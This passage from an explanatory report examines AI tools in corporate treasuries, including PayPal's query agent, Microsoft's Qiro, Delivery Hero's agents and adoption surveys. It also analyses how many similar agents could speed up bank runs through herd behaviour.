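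The dangerous mistake is for the software to wrongly rate the report as low risk at the start of that process. The treasurer may then never see the $8 million estimate, so nobody has an odd-looking number to question. An agent that only answers questions avoids this mistake, but it also can't warn anyone about a news story.

Qiro is also harder to test than PayPal's agent. An accountant can calculate a company's peso exposure on 30 June and compare it with the PayPal agent's answer. But whether a news report deserved a "high" rating is still partly a matter of judgment afterwards, because the warning may have been a good one even if the peso didn't fall.

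Bundy listed other recommendations, such as moving money between accounts to avoid an overdraft. Staff can also use the tool to check a payment's status. Treasurers would still "make the ultimate decisions", she said, though she thought the tool could take over low-value tasks, including some cash management. Unlike PayPal's conversational agent, Qiro proposes what to do. It has more in common with the counterparty agent that PayPal had nearly finished in July.

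Microsoft expects Qiro to save 8,000 hours a year, or nearly four full-time jobs. This forecast is hard to compare with the 1,700 hours PayPal says it has saved through its new method of cash positioning, because the work is also different. Microsoft says it launched Qiro in three months, which presumably covers building the tool but not organising the exposure data it depends on. Organising the data was the slow part at PayPal.

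Microsoft also has a commercial interest in Qiro, since its summary lists the Azure products behind the tool, which other companies can buy. Qiro won the AI category of the Adam Smith Awards. Treasury Today reported that the judges credited it with removing delays and providing "real-time treasury (information)". The two runners-up from outside Microsoft were SiriusXM, a radio company, and the charity Save the Children, so interest in these tools extends beyond technology companies.

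### Delivery Hero's chatbot, bots and agents

Delivery Hero, a German food delivery group that operates in about 70 countries, is the only company on the shortlist described as having agents that act on their own. The public evidence for this is one sentence, but much more detail is available about what its treasury built earlier.

Two Delivery Hero treasury managers, Christian Schmahl and Can Akcal, told a conference in Budapest about their work. EuroFinance published an account of it, *How Delivery Hero's treasury built a triple win with technology*, in January 2026. They began with a chatbot inside the company's messaging system. It draws on the treasury's policies, manuals, training material and frequently asked questions, and employees can write to it in their own language. Colleagues checked its answers in Turkish, German and Korean.

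This is a much easier task than the one PayPal's agent handles. An employee might ask who has to approve a new bank account, and the answer is in a document. The chatbot doesn't need data on how much money is in the account.

Akcal said the chatbot averaged close to 0.9 and that a score of 0.7 was already good. He didn't explain the scale, which could be the share of correct answers, a user rating, or a measure of how closely an answer matches the source document. He also said the regional teams no longer send questions to the central treasury. That is good evidence that people use the chatbot, but weaker evidence that its answers are right, because an employee who believes a wrong answer also has no reason to ask the central treasury.

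The treasury's other gains came from bots that follow fixed rules, like the ones PayPal's staff had set up. Schmahl used to spend four hours at a time copying figures between systems to arrange funding within the group, and a bot now does it in seconds. Another bot sends the finance chief a cash report at 9 a.m. each day. Schmahl said the funding bot doesn't make mistakes, which is fair if he means typing errors, but it would still copy a wrong amount if given one.

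Across the whole group, about 150 bots save some 17,000 hours a month, roughly the work of 98 full-time employees. The figure covers every department, and bots of this kind don't need a language model, so it doesn't measure the results of the treasury's AI.

By July, EuroFinance was describing a different stage. Its shortlist credits Delivery Hero with moving "from dashboards to autonomous action" and with "execution-ready agents that identify and trigger" liquidity, currency and risk measures. It is unclear from "trigger" whether an employee must approve these measures. If one subsidiary had €5 million more than it needed and another was €3 million short, an agent could identify this and either prepare a €3 million transfer for approval or send the money itself. Either would count as triggering the transfer, though "execution-ready" arguably fits preparing it for approval better.

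The only result EuroFinance mentions is that the agents dramatically cut query times, which doesn't help to judge the actions they take. A treasurer would want to know how many transfers the agents had started, the largest amount they could move without approval, and how often someone had to reverse a transfer. Delivery Hero may well be ahead of PayPal, but EuroFinance gives too little detail to establish that.

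### ServiceNow and Naturgy

ServiceNow's project is the closest to PayPal's. The software company combined the data from its separate treasury systems on one platform and uses AI to analyse cash and improve forecasts. PayPal did much the same, using a central store that EuroFinance calls a "data warehouse" and PayPal's own treasury technologist called a data lake. ServiceNow won a different Adam Smith award, for its use of technology, partly because it developed its system with suppliers. If other companies can buy the result, it may spread more easily than a tool PayPal built for itself.

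Naturgy uses AI in managing guarantees, forecasting and supporting decisions. Guarantees are promises by a bank to pay if a company fails to meet an obligation. Energy companies often need them for large projects, and each one has its own wording, amount and expiry date. A language model should be good at extracting those details from documents. Nothing in Naturgy's entry suggests that the AI moves money.

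The clearest improvement in the awards was in another category, where the drug maker AstraZeneca used AI to extend its cash forecasts from one week to five. Treasury Today credits machine learning models and better forecasting technology, so this was probably not a conversational agent. Unlike a chat response, a five-week forecast can be checked against the company's actual cash when the period ends.

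### How common these tools are

Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research firm whose clients include banks, surveyed 142 large companies around the world in the first quarter of 2026. Almost half of the treasuries expected to be using AI to forecast cash flows within 12 months, and a third expected to use it against fraud, according to the firm's *Companies Overhauling Treasury Departments with AI and Other Digital Tools* (2026).

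*Tech in corporate treasury* (Miarka, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents either used AI to reconcile accounts or planned to within 12 months. Nearly half said the same of treasury reporting and of liquidity planning. Tobias Miarka runs research on corporate banking, and his article appeared in *flow*, the Deutsche Bank publication that also published PayPal's case study.

These results count treasuries that already use AI together with those that only plan to, so actual use in early 2026 could have been well below half. The sample was also only 142 companies, so a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the companies had been chosen at random, which they probably weren't.

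The findings about existing systems are more useful for judging which companies could run an agent like PayPal's. About 40% of the treasuries, or some 57 companies, used several enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems with little connection between them. ERP software handles a company's accounts, purchases and stock, so a treasury needs its data to predict what the company will pay and receive. About one in five treasuries still ran on spreadsheets and manual work, and PayPal's would have been close to that group in 2022.

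Miarka names data problems and a shortage of in-house expertise as the obstacles. Companies said they wanted to connect their systems and automate manual work, but fewer than a quarter named better data quality as a top priority. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's press release, though, says that improving data ranks highly on the list. Both can be true if the companies named many different priorities. Miarka thinks giving data quality such low priority may be a mistake, and PayPal's experience supports his view.

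The November story about PayPal gives a far higher number. According to the PYMNTS summary, the share of finance teams using generative AI for cash flow management rose from 16% to 80%. The summary cites PYMNTS Intelligence, the outlet's research arm, as the source, but no public PYMNTS survey seems to contain both figures, so their dates, sample and exact question are unknown.

The nearest match is PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Take Control of Enterprise Gen AI* (2026), which compares finance chiefs' answers from July and December 2025. By December, 86.7% used generative AI for capital management, "more than double" the July share. This can't be the same result as the rise from 16% to 80%, because both the final share and the growth differ. "Cash flow management" may have been a separate question in the same survey. If it was, use rose fivefold in five months, which would be surprisingly fast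 for finance departments.

The survey may also have been small. PYMNTS Intelligence gives no sample size on its summary page, but three of its December percentages are 86.7%, 35% and 23.3%. If everyone answered every question, the smallest sample that fits all three is 60 people (52, 21 and 14 of them), though a larger one could fit too. With 60 people, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about ten points. A jump from 16% to 80% would still be far too large to be chance, but it could reflect how respondents understood "use".

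The word "generative" probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys. PYMNTS asked finance chiefs about generative AI, while Crisil asked about any kind of AI in treasury departments. PayPal's machine-learning forecast of payment flows would count as AI for Crisil but not as generative AI for PYMNTS. But an analyst who pastes a cash forecast into ChatGPT for a summary is using generative AI for cash flow management, even though no payment depends on that summary.

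A company can start using AI without deciding to. Miarka reports that many companies will use AI features that suppliers such as SAP and Oracle build into software the companies already pay for. It is hard to tell from a survey whether a treasury relies on such a feature or merely has access to it.

The finding that 80% use AI doesn't show that agents run even a small share of treasuries. PYMNTS's later report, *How Large US Companies Put AI Agents to Work* (2026), says that large American companies have brought agents in, but "Getting permission to do the work is taking longer". The finance chiefs in the earlier survey expected full integration of generative AI to take another 6.3 years on average, nearly twice their previous estimate.

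### What happens if many agents make the same decision

As more treasuries let agents act, herd behaviour could arise among agents that act alike, even if each works as intended. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments*, published on 21 September 2026, covers payments that AI agents plan or start themselves. Its summary lists possible herd behaviour among several dangers, which also include manipulation, cyberattacks and uncertainty about who is liable for a mistake.

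Three days later, PYMNTS applied the warning to corporate treasuries and asked what would happen if 10,000 of their agents made the same decision at once, such as moving cash, buying hedges or abandoning a bank. The Bundesbank's summary mentions liquidity management, but it is about payments in general and doesn't single out company treasuries.

Suppose 100 companies each keep $80 million at a bank that has $4 billion in cash and the rest of its money in loans and bonds. If one company leaves, the bank pays out 2% of its cash and can keep operating. If 60 companies leave over two weeks, the bank loses an average of $480 million per working day and has some time to borrow or find new deposits.

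Suppose instead that every company has an agent with instructions to protect the company's cash and the authority to move it. At 9 a.m., investors start demanding a much higher interest rate to lend to the bank. Within minutes, 60 agents rate the bank as too risky and withdraw $4.8 billion, leaving it $800 million short. If the bank has to cover the gap by selling bonds for 10% less than their value in its accounts, it must sell $889 million of them and lose $89 million. News of the loss gives the other 40 agents a reason to withdraw too.

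Once other companies start to withdraw their deposits, a company that stays may not get its money back, so withdrawing is sensible for each company even though it is disastrous for the bank. More accurate agents wouldn't solve this, because no agent in this example has malfunctioned.

Agents could also cause trouble by all holding back payments at once. Aldasoro and Desai's policy brief warns that widespread reliance on similar models or suppliers could lead to such correlated behaviour. According to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper makes the same point about agents that use similar models and signals. Companies will probably end up with similar agents if they mostly use the AI that comes with software from a few large suppliers.

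AI agents would mainly speed up bank runs, which already happen without them. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, before treasuries had such agents. Many treasuries also have written rules about credit ratings. If a hundred of them require staff to leave a bank when its rating falls below a certain grade, a downgrade past that point will lead them all to withdraw, whether staff or agents carry out the rule.

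Copies of one language model also may not all do the same thing. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI investors decided whether to pull their money out of a fund, knowing that others might do so too. The simulation compared language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which choices pay off.

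The Q-learning investors all pulled out, even when the fund was healthy. They learned to leave after a few bad outcomes, and because they always left, they never learned that staying would have been fine. The language models never pulled out of a healthy fund. When the fund's condition was middling, some pulled out and others stayed, because identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do.

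That result is encouraging, since treasury agents are usually built on language models, but it has limits. In the bank example, if just half of the 100 companies left, they would take the bank's entire $4 billion. The split also disappeared when Anand and colleagues gave each model its own imprecise information about the fund. The models' beliefs became more alike, and they took the same action. Real treasuries all have this kind of information about their banks. Language models can also agree strongly when one choice looks prudent, as the model in Aldasoro and Desai's experiment did in their simplest test.

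The Bundesbank is fairly calm. It writes in its article that agents still have a small share of the payments market and that most of the technology is at an early stage. Köhler-Geib, a member of its board, told Schreiber and Zydra in *Why AI poses a threat to the financial markets* that models trained on the same data can quickly move in the same direction, but that the risks aren't necessarily greater than those of the past 15 years of automated trading. She also pointed out that regulations against excessively similar reactions already exist, and that central banks are studying AI agents in a simulated market. However, she was talking mainly about shares. A stock exchange can suspend trading for an hour, but there is no equivalent for companies' bank deposits.

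The limits and human checkpoints that PYMNTS recommends for companies would slow down treasury agents that were all making the same move at once. They would help less if the human reviewers all received the same alarming recommendation.

A tool that only answers questions contributes less directly to many companies withdrawing money from the same bank at once. If a PayPal employee asks how much money the company has at a particular bank, the answer comes from PayPal's own records and includes no advice to withdraw it. The employee may then call the bank, ask a colleague or do nothing, and employees at other companies will take different amounts of time to respond. Qiro would contribute more directly because it turns public news into recommendations, and similar tools at other companies would use the same news.

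An agent can speed up a bank run just by answering a question. After a bank scare, a treasurer has to add up deposits, hedges and bonds before deciding what to move. If an agent cuts that work from a day to a minute, the treasurer can start withdrawing money a day earlier.
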